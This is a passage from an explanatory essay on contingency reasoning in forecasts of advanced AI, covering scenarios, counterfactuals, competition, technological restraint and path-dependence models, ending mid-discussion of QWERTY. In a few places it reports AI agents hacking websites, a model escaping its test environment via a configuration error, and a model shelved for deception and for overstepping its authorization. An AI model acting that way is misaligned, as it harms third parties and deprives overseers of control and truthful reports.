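# Contingency reasoning in forecasts of advanced AI

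## What it means to say that AI's future could go otherwise

Contingency reasoning is the part of forecasting that deals with how the future could turn out differently, which events or choices would change it, and by how much. For example, *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a small group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes a world that gets superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) in 2040. The group writes that without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, superintelligence would have come in 2030. The two futures are the same until the late 2020s, when an American president proposes a joint regulatory regime for AI and China accepts.

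Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario's text, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. The forecasters estimate that 98.5% of existing chips could be traced this way. Without the deal, they expect events to resemble their earlier scenario, which Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarize as ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the dangerous stretch of development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" under the deal.

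Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depends on particular earlier events or choices that could have gone otherwise. If the AI Futures Project is right, the date of superintelligence is highly contingent, since one agreement moves it by ten years. Its arrival is much less contingent, because it happens with or without the agreement. "The future of AI is contingent" is therefore too vague to argue with. A claim of contingency needs to name both the outcome and the event it depends on, so that people can disagree usefully. For example, one reader who replied to the group's announcement thinks that researchers will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. If so, controlling giant data centres would achieve little, and the date would depend on the agreement far less than it does in the scenario. Others answered that the plan also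 tries to slow the search for better algorithms.

### Uncertainty, chance and control

People often say "contingent" when they mean "uncertain". The scenario *AI 2027* notes that language models have seemed to need many orders of magnitude more data and computing power than people do to reach human-level performance. Nobody knows whether today's methods can close that gap, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits of current approaches among the cruxes that divide forecasters. But facts about learning algorithms may already settle the answer, much as an alloy has a melting point before anyone measures it. If so, the answer is uncertain but not contingent, and no political agreement will change it. Conversely, being certain that something happened doesn't mean it had to happen. Everyone knows that war broke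 out in 1914, but scholars still argue over whether it was inevitable.

AI's future might also depend a good deal on chance, such as where a stray agent happens to go. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. From any government's standpoint, it was luck that the portal was Australian and not Chinese. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, doubts that after such an incident between them, Washington and Beijing would know how to assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way.

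An accident makes an outcome contingent, and so matters to a forecaster, only if the outcome would have been different without it. Jensen Huang's abrupt resignation as head of the chip maker Nvidia upset the run-up to the November 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, but analysts expected the talks to survive it, and the two presidents met anyway. Much contingency also comes from deliberate decisions that involve hardly any luck.

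The deal in *AI 2040* is outside the direct control of almost everyone who cares about it, because it depends on two governments. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After their November meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These agreements fall far short of audited data centres. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that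 an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The date of superintelligence may be as contingent as the AI Futures Project believes, yet an engineer at an AI company or a minister in Brazil may still be unable to change it. Chan's judgement of a treaty's likelihood is compatible with the group's claim about how much a treaty would change.

### Replaying the tape

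The most careful work on what "contingent" means comes from the philosophy of biology and starts from a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989). The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some point in the past, erasing everything after it, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result. His favourite example was the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed full of strange early animals. Only a few of their lineages survived, including that of *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of the vertebrates. Gould thought these lineages might have survived by something like a lottery. In a rerun, *Pikaia* might die out, and humans would then perhaps never evolve.

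Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, distinguishes two senses of contingency. The first is unpredictability, which means that evolution can lead to different outcomes from the same starting point in the same environment. The second is causal dependence, which means that different starting points lead to different outcomes, so the outcome reflects its particular past. Beatty contrasts causal dependence with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its position doesn't show where it started. Whales, unlike fish, descend from four-legged ancestors, and although they have lost their legs, they still have small remnants of a pelvis. Beatty also gives a combined definition, in which the earlier states are necessary (or nearly so) for the outcome but don't guarantee it.

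Biologists have since run something close to the real experiment. Beatty's later essay *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required* describes how Richard Lenski and his colleagues kept twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical conditions. The growth medium contained citrate, which the bacteria could not use. After 30,000 generations, none of the populations had evolved the ability to use it. By 31,500 generations, one had. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors and rerun its evolution from before the breakthrough. The ability evolved again repeatedly. The experiment shows unpredictability, because identical populations evolved differently, and causal dependence, because one lineage's earlier history had put the breakthrough within its reach.

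Both senses of contingency, unpredictability and causal dependence, apply to AI, although we can't rerun history to test them. If we could replay events many times from today, and the United States and China reached a deal in some runs but not in others, the deal would be contingent in the unpredictability sense. No forecaster, however well informed about the present, could do better than give odds. Causal dependence concerns whether the world of 2060 would still be different because they had or hadn't signed. If so, early intervention has lasting effects, but these fade if AI development tends toward the same outcome either way.

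One sense can hold without the other. Where a train ends up after a junction depends entirely on how the points are set, but anyone who knows the setting can predict it. We can predict that a marble dropped at random into a bowl will settle at the bottom, even though we can't predict its path.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast gives a probability for an outcome that someone can later check. A scenario is a concrete account of one way events could unfold, with or without a probability. A plan says what somebody should do and what they expect to happen as a result. The three are easy to confuse because each can be written as a story with dates.

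The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction", although it goes year by year like a forecast. Alexander's post explains that the writers stipulate that America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as they believe it really would. The 2040 date therefore assumes that the plan goes ahead, and it is a mistake to quote it as the group's best guess at when superintelligence will arrive. *AI 2027*, by contrast, follows what its authors found most plausible up to a branch point (a decision after which two accounts of the future diverge), and then continues to two endings. They offer neither ending as a roadmap.

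Scenarios can also be used to test plans. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed one of the scenario's authors for Lawfare, describes *AI 2040* as "scenario scrutiny", which means taking a policy and writing out in detail how it might work in practice. A proposal that sounds fine in a paragraph may prove unworkable when someone has to specify who inspects which building in which year. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, starts with the scenarios instead. It gives policymakers a range of futures so that they can find out which of their policies hold up across the range.

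Probabilities introduce a further distinction, which underlies most of the later difficulties. Y stands for an outcome, such as superintelligence existing before 2035, and X stands for an event that may bear on it, such as the United States and China signing a verified deal by 2029. A forecaster can ask three questions.

- How likely is Y? This is a plain forecast, written P(Y). It averages over the futures with a deal and the futures without one.
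- How likely is Y, given that we observe X happen? This is a conditional forecast, written P(Y | X).
- How likely is Y if somebody brings X about? This is an effect forecast, written P(Y | do(X)).

Conditional forecasts and effect forecasts sound alike but can differ. In *AI 2040*, the American government turns to China only after several frightening moments have convinced it that events are out of control. A forecaster who sees a deal signed may therefore conclude that AI has advanced further than she thought, which makes an early date more likely, even though the deal itself makes it less likely. A conditional forecast includes both this evidence and the deal's effects, while an effect forecast includes only the effects.

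Sarma and colleagues make a similar point from the perspective of people who use forecasts. They write that decision makers have neglected forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how the expected timeline would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. This is an improvement, but their complaint calls for effect forecasts. A conditional forecast can substitute for an effect forecast only when the choice in question isn't itself a result of other factors driving the outcome.

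A counterfactual is the effect question asked about the past: what would have happened had some event been different? The claim that superintelligence would have come in 2030 but for the two governments is a counterfactual for the story's characters in 2040, but an effect forecast for its readers in 2026. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, argues that historians need counterfactuals, because anyone who holds that x caused y assumes that, other things being equal, y would not have happened without x. But nobody can rerun history to check them. When Lebow suggested that the First World War might have been avoided had Franz Ferdinand and his wife not been murdered, colleagues often told him that Europe was on the brink of war and something else would have started it. The known facts of 1914 don't settle this dispute about contingency.

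How one imagines the change also matters. Beatty objects to rewinding the past and then altering it, since this leaves unexplained how the altered event could have come about. He prefers to go back to a moment when both possibilities were open and let events run from there. Similarly, when forecasters ask what would follow from X, the question is better if X could actually happen from the present state of the world.

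### Where the methods come from

Scenario writing as a method goes back to Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Planners had no record of such wars to extrapolate from, so they had to reason through possible ones. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, before the 1973 oil shock, his team gave managers several accounts of the future oil market, including one in which prices rose sharply. Shell still publishes scenarios, and CFG discusses Shell's 2025 set as a precedent for work on AI, along with the socio-economic pathways that climate researchers use.

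Many historians regarded counterfactuals as a parlour game. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) brought together scholars who wanted to make the practice more rigorous, with chapters on the Cuban missile crisis and on rerunning history by computer simulation, and a commentary on the psychological biases that affect such reasoning. Philip Tetlock later ran large forecasting tournaments. In AI, scenarios came first. Daniel Kokotajlo, now head of the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story without branches, in 2021. *AI 2027* followed in 2025 with two endings, and then *AI 2040* with a plan. Checking lags well behind, and Sarma and colleagues report that the field still lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to calibrate its methods.

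A forecaster works in roughly this order. She first asks which outcomes are likely on any path and which depend on the path, then how much an early choice matters, including whether it could lead to lock-in, a state that is very hard to leave. Then she builds scenarios and corrects her judgement for hindsight bias and the persuasiveness of vivid stories before she assigns probabilities to the branches. Only then can she estimate what a given choice would change, plan for several futures at once, and assess AI risks that depend on what people decide to do. Finally, she asks how much of this the evidence supports.

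## Telling what is likely on any path from what depends on the path

Whether an outcome looks inevitable depends a good deal on how specifically someone describes it. The outcome "some developer builds AI that automates most coding" may well be convergent, meaning that most paths lead to it, because several companies in at least two countries are working towards it and success by any of them would count. The more specific outcome "an American company builds it first, under rules that require outside audits" excludes most of those paths. A forecaster can be nearly certain that someone will build such a system and still have no idea who will build it or under what rules.

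A forecaster first needs to decide how much detail her description of the outcome contains. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Some common gauge was probably coming on almost any path, since trains that can't cross from one line to another cost everyone money. The particular width depended partly on who won the war. Two people can disagree about whether standardization was inevitable because one means a common gauge and the other means that width.

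How specifically to describe an outcome depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who thinks any superintelligence would be dangerous should ask whether anyone will build one. Someone who worries about a single government or company gaining too much power needs to know who will build it first and how far ahead of the others they will be. The description also needs a date, because an outcome that is almost certain by 2060 may be very uncertain by 2030.

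### Three questions about a claimed branch

Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow studied how experts on world politics argue about claims of contingency. They distinguished three ways to challenge such a claim, and each can serve as a question. Could the earlier event have been different? Would the change have had the claimed effects? Would history have returned to its course anyway?

The murder of Franz Ferdinand in 1914 shows how the answers can differ. He could easily have lived, since one conspirator's bomb had already missed him that morning and his car stopped near another conspirator because the driver took a wrong turn. It is harder to say what Austria-Hungary would have done about Serbia that summer had he survived, although he had opposed a war with Serbia before. Lebow's colleagues could have granted all of this and still objected, as they did, that something else would have started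 the war. But that objection needs evidence too. Europe had come through crises in 1911, 1912 and 1913 without a general war, so another crisis need not have caused one.

Historians also follow a rule, often called minimal rewrite, of changing as little of the past as possible when they imagine an alternative. To imagine that Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived his visit to Sarajevo, a historian can suppose that his driver didn't take a wrong turn. Someone who imagines a Serbia without nationalists has to change decades of Balkan history, and then can't tell which change prevented the war. But a forecaster who considers only small changes will tend to conclude that history depends on small things, because a wrong turn is easier to imagine away than a decade of military planning.

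The same questions apply to the common claim that OpenAI started the present AI race by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI could have waited, perhaps until its next model was ready the following March. The release also had much of the effect people attribute to it, since investment surged and rivals hurried out their own products. The claim is weakest on whether the race would have started anyway. Anthropic had trained its own assistant, Claude, months earlier and held it back, and Google had been working on a conversational model since at least 2021. Some company would probably have released a good chatbot to the public within a year or two. The release made OpenAI the leader and may have started the race sooner, but there would probably have been a race without it.

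The same questions apply to future events. For the American-Chinese deal in *AI 2040*, a forecaster would ask whether the two governments could plausibly sign it, whether controlling chips would slow AI, and whether better algorithms would later make up for the delay. Experts tend to raise such doubts only about counterfactuals that threaten their own theories, so she should question the branches she likes just as strictly.

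### What happens if one developer stops

Whether an outcome would happen on any path often depends on how many people are pursuing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers each have an independent 30% chance of reaching some capability within a decade. The probability that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 83%. In general, if n developers each have an independent chance p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

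If one of the five developers abstains, the probability that at least one succeeds falls by only about seven percentage points, to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Abstaining changes the outcome only if that developer would have succeeded and the other four would all have failed, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 7%.

| Developers still trying | Chance that at least one succeeds | Fall when the latest one stopped |
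|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | – |
| 4 | 76% | 7 points |
| 3 | 66% | 10 points |
| 2 | 51% | 15 points |
| 1 | 30% | 21 points |
| 0 | 0% | 30 points |

Each abstention matters more than the one before. A company that would achieve little by stopping alone could achieve a lot by joining three others that have already stopped. If a rule binding all five developers halves each one's chance to 15%, the probability that at least one succeeds falls to 56%. If the rule forbids the work and everyone obeys, the probability is zero, and if one developer cheats, it is 30%. The seven-point figure for one company's restraint is therefore almost no guide to what a law would do, though people sometimes argue against regulation because such restraint would be futile.

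The date of the first success is easier to change than the chance that some developer succeeds within ten years. If each developer that hasn't yet succeeded has a constant chance per year of doing so, the median wait is 3.9 years with five developers and 4.9 years with four. One developer's abstention therefore delays the median by about a year, which could matter a great deal to someone who needs the time for safety work.

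These figures assume that each developer's success is independent of the others', but real developers read the same papers, buy chips from the same suppliers and hire each other's staff. Above all, they face the same unknown facts about how hard the problem is. Suppose the capability is equally likely to be easy or hard to reach with today's methods. Each developer has a 55% chance of success if it is easy and a 5% chance if it is hard, so each one's overall chance is still 30%. But the probability that at least one succeeds is 98% in the easy case and 23% in the hard one, which averages to 60%. If one developer abstains, the average falls to 57%.

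Correlation lowers the probability of the outcome from 83% to 60% and the effect of one abstention from seven percentage points to three. In the extreme case, where the developers all succeed or all fail together, the probability is 30% whether one of them tries or all of them do. The outcome is then very uncertain, but it doesn't depend on whether any particular company takes part.

Rivals may also react. If one company stops and the other four ease off, lowering each one's chance of success from 30% to 20%, the probability that at least one succeeds drops from 83% to 59%. If they instead hire its researchers and buy its chips, raising each one's chance to 35%, the probability only drops to 82%. A forecaster estimating the effect of one company's restraint should therefore spend most of her effort on how the others would respond.

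### The argument from competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology largely sets its own course and society adapts to it. Jedlička, who cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe on the subject, distinguishes a strong form from a weaker one. In the strong form, technology follows an internal logic and determines social change. In the weaker form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still matters more.

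Dafoe argues that military and economic competition could make something like this true. A state that refuses a useful weapon may lose a war to one that adopts it, and a firm that refuses a cheaper process may lose its customers. After enough rounds of competition, most of the remaining states and firms are ones that adopted the technology, whether or not anyone wanted that result. Japan's rulers, for example, had kept most foreigners out for two centuries, but after American warships arrived in 1853, the country built a modern army and industry within a few decades. The argument works best for broad outcomes over long periods and leaves plenty of room for choice about details and timing.

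The argument from competition needs four premises, and each can fail. The technology has to give a large advantage, rivals have to be able to get it, the penalty for refusing it has to arrive before circumstances change, and the competitors have to be unable to make an agreement that holds. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. It also asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories clearly think that an agreement is possible but that nobody yet has the means to make one work.

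*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from Donald Trump as obstacles. All are serious, but they differ in how lasting they are. Rivalry between states is as old as states themselves, while a president's opposition ends when he leaves office or changes his mind.

Simultaneous invention is some of the best evidence for determinism. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had telephones at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. But such a list omits feasible technologies that nobody invented, so we can't use it to estimate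 how often that happens. The cases also concern who invented something first, and we can learn little from them about how people went on to use it.

Belief in determinism can also help make it true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that such beliefs have real consequences when influential people hold them, even if technology doesn't drive history. A chief executive who is sure her rivals will never slow down has no reason to offer to slow down herself, and her rivals will then see that her company won't slow down either.

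### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has collected evidence on the other side. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he writes that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. He lists about 160 candidates but says that many need much more analysis. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made a similar case in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), citing examples such as human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and some kinds of medical research.

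A case of technological restraint counts against determinism only if the technology was feasible and valuable to the people who refrained, they refrained by choice, and the restraint lasted. Many proposed cases fail at least one of these conditions. Early electric cars lost to petrol cars, perhaps partly because of fashion and habit, but batteries were also heavy and weak for most of the following century. If the batteries explain the result, nobody was showing restraint. Most countries may have given up biological weapons partly because the weapons are hard to aim and control, in which case they lost little by giving them up.

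Nuclear weapons are a better case. Sweden had the scientists, the industry and a reason to build a bomb. It worked towards one in the 1950s but gave up the idea in the 1960s. Ten other countries have built one, though South Africa later dismantled its bombs, so Sweden's restraint affected who has nuclear weapons without preventing them from existing. Similarly, many countries slowed or stopped building nuclear reactors, while France came to rely on them for most of its electricity.

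Human reproductive cloning and gene editing come closest to being technologies that everyone refrains from using. More than twenty-five years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has credibly shown that a human has been cloned. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. His experiment disproved any forecast that no edited baby would ever be born, but the forecast that no industry would produce them has been right so far.

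The AI debate divides on this point. If a single superintelligence anywhere could be catastrophic, restraint has to cover everyone, as the bottom rows of the table suggest, and one person who ignores it, as He Jiankui did, is enough to defeat it. If the danger grows with the number of people who build and use such systems, the kind of partial restraint that has kept edited babies rare would do a lot of good. People may also be more tempted to build an AI system than to clone a child, because the system can earn its owner money almost at once. The historical cases show that people sometimes forgo a valuable technology, but none closely matches a product on which several of the world's richest companies have staked their futures.

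### Slow adoption and social conflict

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, defend a different kind of convergence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that this spread takes decades because organizations have to change how they work, and people, laws and habits change slowly. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came later, after they had rearranged whole buildings around many small motors and trained workers for the new layout.

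If they are right, economic change will be gradual on most paths, whichever company leads and however fast the models improve. The claim is strong for hospitals, courts and power stations, where mistakes are costly and regulators insist on testing. It is weaker where AI can have large effects without spreading through the economy. *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which a company can do internally. Slow adoption also may not protect organizations that haven't adopted AI, since an AI system can still break into their systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Productivity may therefore grow gradually on most paths, but slow diffusion may be a poor basis for predicting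 accidents.

Jedlička's August 2026 paper gives a different argument against a smooth path. It criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their economy, culture and politics to AI systems. He objects that the feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse and that the public doesn't resist. He expects people to fight back. Workers who lose their jobs may organize, and people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies may organize against those companies. Skilled professionals may do this better than nineteenth-century labourers could, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI. The results will also differ between the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ.

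His most original suggestion is that the turning point may come before the technology. If enough people expect superintelligence and act on that expectation, they could speed it up, delay it or stop it, so a forecast of superintelligence could prove wrong because people believed it.

This is a good reason to include politics in a forecast, but it doesn't show that politics will change the outcome. One of Jedlička's own examples is the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and he concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Mechanized weaving spread anyway, so the revolt disrupted the trend only temporarily. He also accepts that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order, and he doesn't offer a systematic procedure for turning his mechanisms into scenarios. Still, his argument can be combined with Narayanan and Kapoor's. Adoption that takes decades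 leaves time for unions, courts and elections to influence it, and their influence is one reason it takes so long.

### The pauses of 2026

These tools can test the claim that the race can't be slowed, and events in 2026 provided some evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any of its development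 over safety.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and briefly reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, and restarted on 1 October. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company announced the restart only on 23 October. For three weeks, outsiders who relied on the company's announcements would have thought the pause was still in effect.

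Also in late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its most advanced model. The New York Times reported that the model had not met safety standards (cited in Moon, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, 2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI still released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October (The Geek, *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra*), and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after cancelling its predecessor.

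Anthropic's later delay looks different. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next flagship model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports him saying that no safety incident caused the delay. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, and Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

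These events refute the simplest version of the claim, that no leading company will give up time for safety while its rivals carry on. OpenAI's two stoppages total 25 days, and Anthropic has promised a delay of at least 42. But much of what OpenAI did was repair work after its agents escaped from their test environments, just as a car maker would stop production to fix faulty brakes. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company will slow down when nothing has just gone wrong, although we have only Anthropic's own account of its motives.

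It is much harder to tell whether AI as a whole is now behind where it would have been without the stoppages, because nobody knows when GPT-6.2 Astra would otherwise have appeared. If it would have appeared in early October, the delay was real, but if the date would have been mid-November, OpenAI made up the lost time or lost none that mattered. The company's engineers may also have fixed faults that would have caused longer delays later. A few months of releases aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, and they are even weaker evidence of what a year-long pause would do.

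There is slightly more evidence on how rivals react. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, and Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's. These companies don't seem to have rushed to exploit a competitor's restraint. But endorsing a slower pace is easy, and none of the pauses covered more than one company. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) found in early December that eleven weeks of such statements and a voluntary accord at the White House had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, regards Amodei's plan as an attempt to burden smaller competitors with costs that only the largest companies can afford.

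The most important claim, that even a rule binding everyone couldn't slow the whole frontier, is therefore still untested. One of Amodei's proposals to Congress would test part of it by requiring every American developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

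## Judging how much early choices matter

A law that made every American developer wait 60 to 90 days might still make a difference in 2040, or its effects might be gone within a year or two, depending on whether later events shrink or enlarge them. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If they close half the gap every year, the lead will be down to about three days after five years. If the lead instead grows by half every year, it will be almost two years by then.

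In a path-dependent process, earlier steps change the odds of later ones. To judge how much an early choice matters, a forecaster needs to know what would preserve or enlarge its effects.

### What keeps an early choice in force

Sunk investment is the simplest mechanism by which early choices last. A company that has already paid for its machines will keep them as long as running them costs less than replacing them. The economic historian Douglas Puffert calls this the least interesting kind of path dependence, because it ends when the machines wear out (*Path Dependence*).

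Standards can last much longer than the equipment built to them, because the parts of a system have to fit together. Railway companies rarely replace all their track and wheels at the same time, so each new part has to match the old ones. No track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in regular use, but over half of the world's railways have the gauge that George Stephenson brought from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle.

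A product has increasing returns when it gets better or cheaper as more people adopt it. Engineers adapted the light-water nuclear reactor from submarines, and Cold War governments rushed it into civilian use. The industry then gained most of its experience with that design, which made it the sensible choice for the next reactor, even though other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much. A lead in AI could grow in a similar way, because the company with the best model earns more money, buys more chips and trains a better model. But its rivals can hire its staff and copy its products, so increasing returns don't guarantee that the lead will grow.

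Institutions can protect an early choice too. British railways carried coal in small, badly maintained wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites an estimate that larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the coal mines owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry those wagons or pay compensation. The railways replaced them only after the government had nationalized both industries. In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that political life is full of such processes, and that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse.

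The term "path dependence" has become popular enough to lose some of its meaning. Page (2006) complains in *Path Dependence* that people now apply it to almost any process in which they can find increasing returns. Naming the mechanism that makes an early choice last helps because it suggests what could end the effect. If the choice lasts because people keep using old machines, its effect may end when the machines wear out, but if it lasts because everyone shares a standard, it may persist until somebody persuades them all to switch at once.

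### The urn

A model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how later steps can matter less than earlier ones. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4. The chance of two reds in the first two draws is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible mixture is still equally likely. In a single long run, the share of red balls settles at a value that could be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

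The expected final share of red always equals the present share, so before the first draw it is 50%. If r of the n balls are red, the next draw adds a red ball with probability r/n. The expected number of red balls is then r + r/n = r(n + 1)/n, and dividing by the new total, n + 1, gives r/n again.

Suppose someone adds one extra red ball. At the start, this makes two of the three balls red and raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. When the urn already holds fifty of each colour, it makes 51 of the 101 balls red and raises the expected share to only 50.5%, so the increase is about 34 times larger at the start.

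| Balls of each colour before the extra red one | Expected final share of red | Chance that red ends with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 75% |
| 5 | 54.5% | 62% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 54% |
| 500 | 50.05% | 51% |

How quickly the extra ball's effect fades depends on which outcome matters. With fifty balls of each colour, the final share of red will probably be between 40% and 60%, and an extra red ball hardly changes that share. But if the outcome depends only on which colour has the majority, as in many votes, the contest is still close, and the extra ball raises red's chance of winning by four percentage points. A late step can therefore affect who wins more than it affects the margin.

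### When one technology takes the whole market

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied a process with a more extreme ending in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. In the numerical version Puffert gives, before anyone has adopted either technology, a person gets 10 units of benefit from the one they prefer and 8 from the other. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 unit to its benefit for everybody.

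At first, people choose the technology they like, so the lead goes up and down like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even those who prefer B get more from A, so everybody chooses A and its lead can only grow. One technology or the other will eventually get far enough ahead, which takes 441 adoptions on average with these figures.

If A has a lead of d adoptions (negative if it is behind), its chance of taking the whole market is (21 + d)/42. One extra adoption of A at the start raises that chance from 50% to 52.4%. Unlike the extra ball in the urn, an extra adoption adds the same 2.4 points whenever it happens, until one technology gains the decisive lead. After that, it adds nothing. An early choice matters in this model because the chance to influence the result may later disappear.

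Undoing the result also gets harder. When A has just gone 21 ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 units would persuade the next person who likes B to choose it. After a hundred more people have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 10 units. In an earlier version of the model, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a government that wants two technologies to coexist faces a further difficulty, because a small subsidy to the weaker one achieves nothing, while a large one may drive the other out.

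Arthur found the opposite result for technologies that become less attractive as more people adopt them. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once builders have used the best sites. If technology A gets too far ahead of B, everyone switches to B until the gap closes. The two end up with equal shares, whichever adopters came first. Economists call such a process ergodic, meaning that its early history doesn't affect where it ends up. Even with increasing returns, two technologies can share the market if the benefits of further adoption level off soon enough.

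The plain Pólya urn is between these extremes. An early draw has a lasting effect, but neither colour takes over completely. That requires stronger feedback, for example if the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After one red draw, the chance of another is then 4/5 instead of 2/3, and there is a 54% chance that every later draw will be red. A forecaster who notices that success in AI breeds success therefore also has to estimate how strong the feedback is. Moderate feedback might preserve a company's market share, while stronger feedback could leave it without competitors.

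### The keyboard dispute

The best-known claim of path dependence concerns the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. Other inventors soon found ways to avoid jams altogether. Some of their machines had a layout called the Ideal, whose home row of ten letters could spell over 70% of English words.

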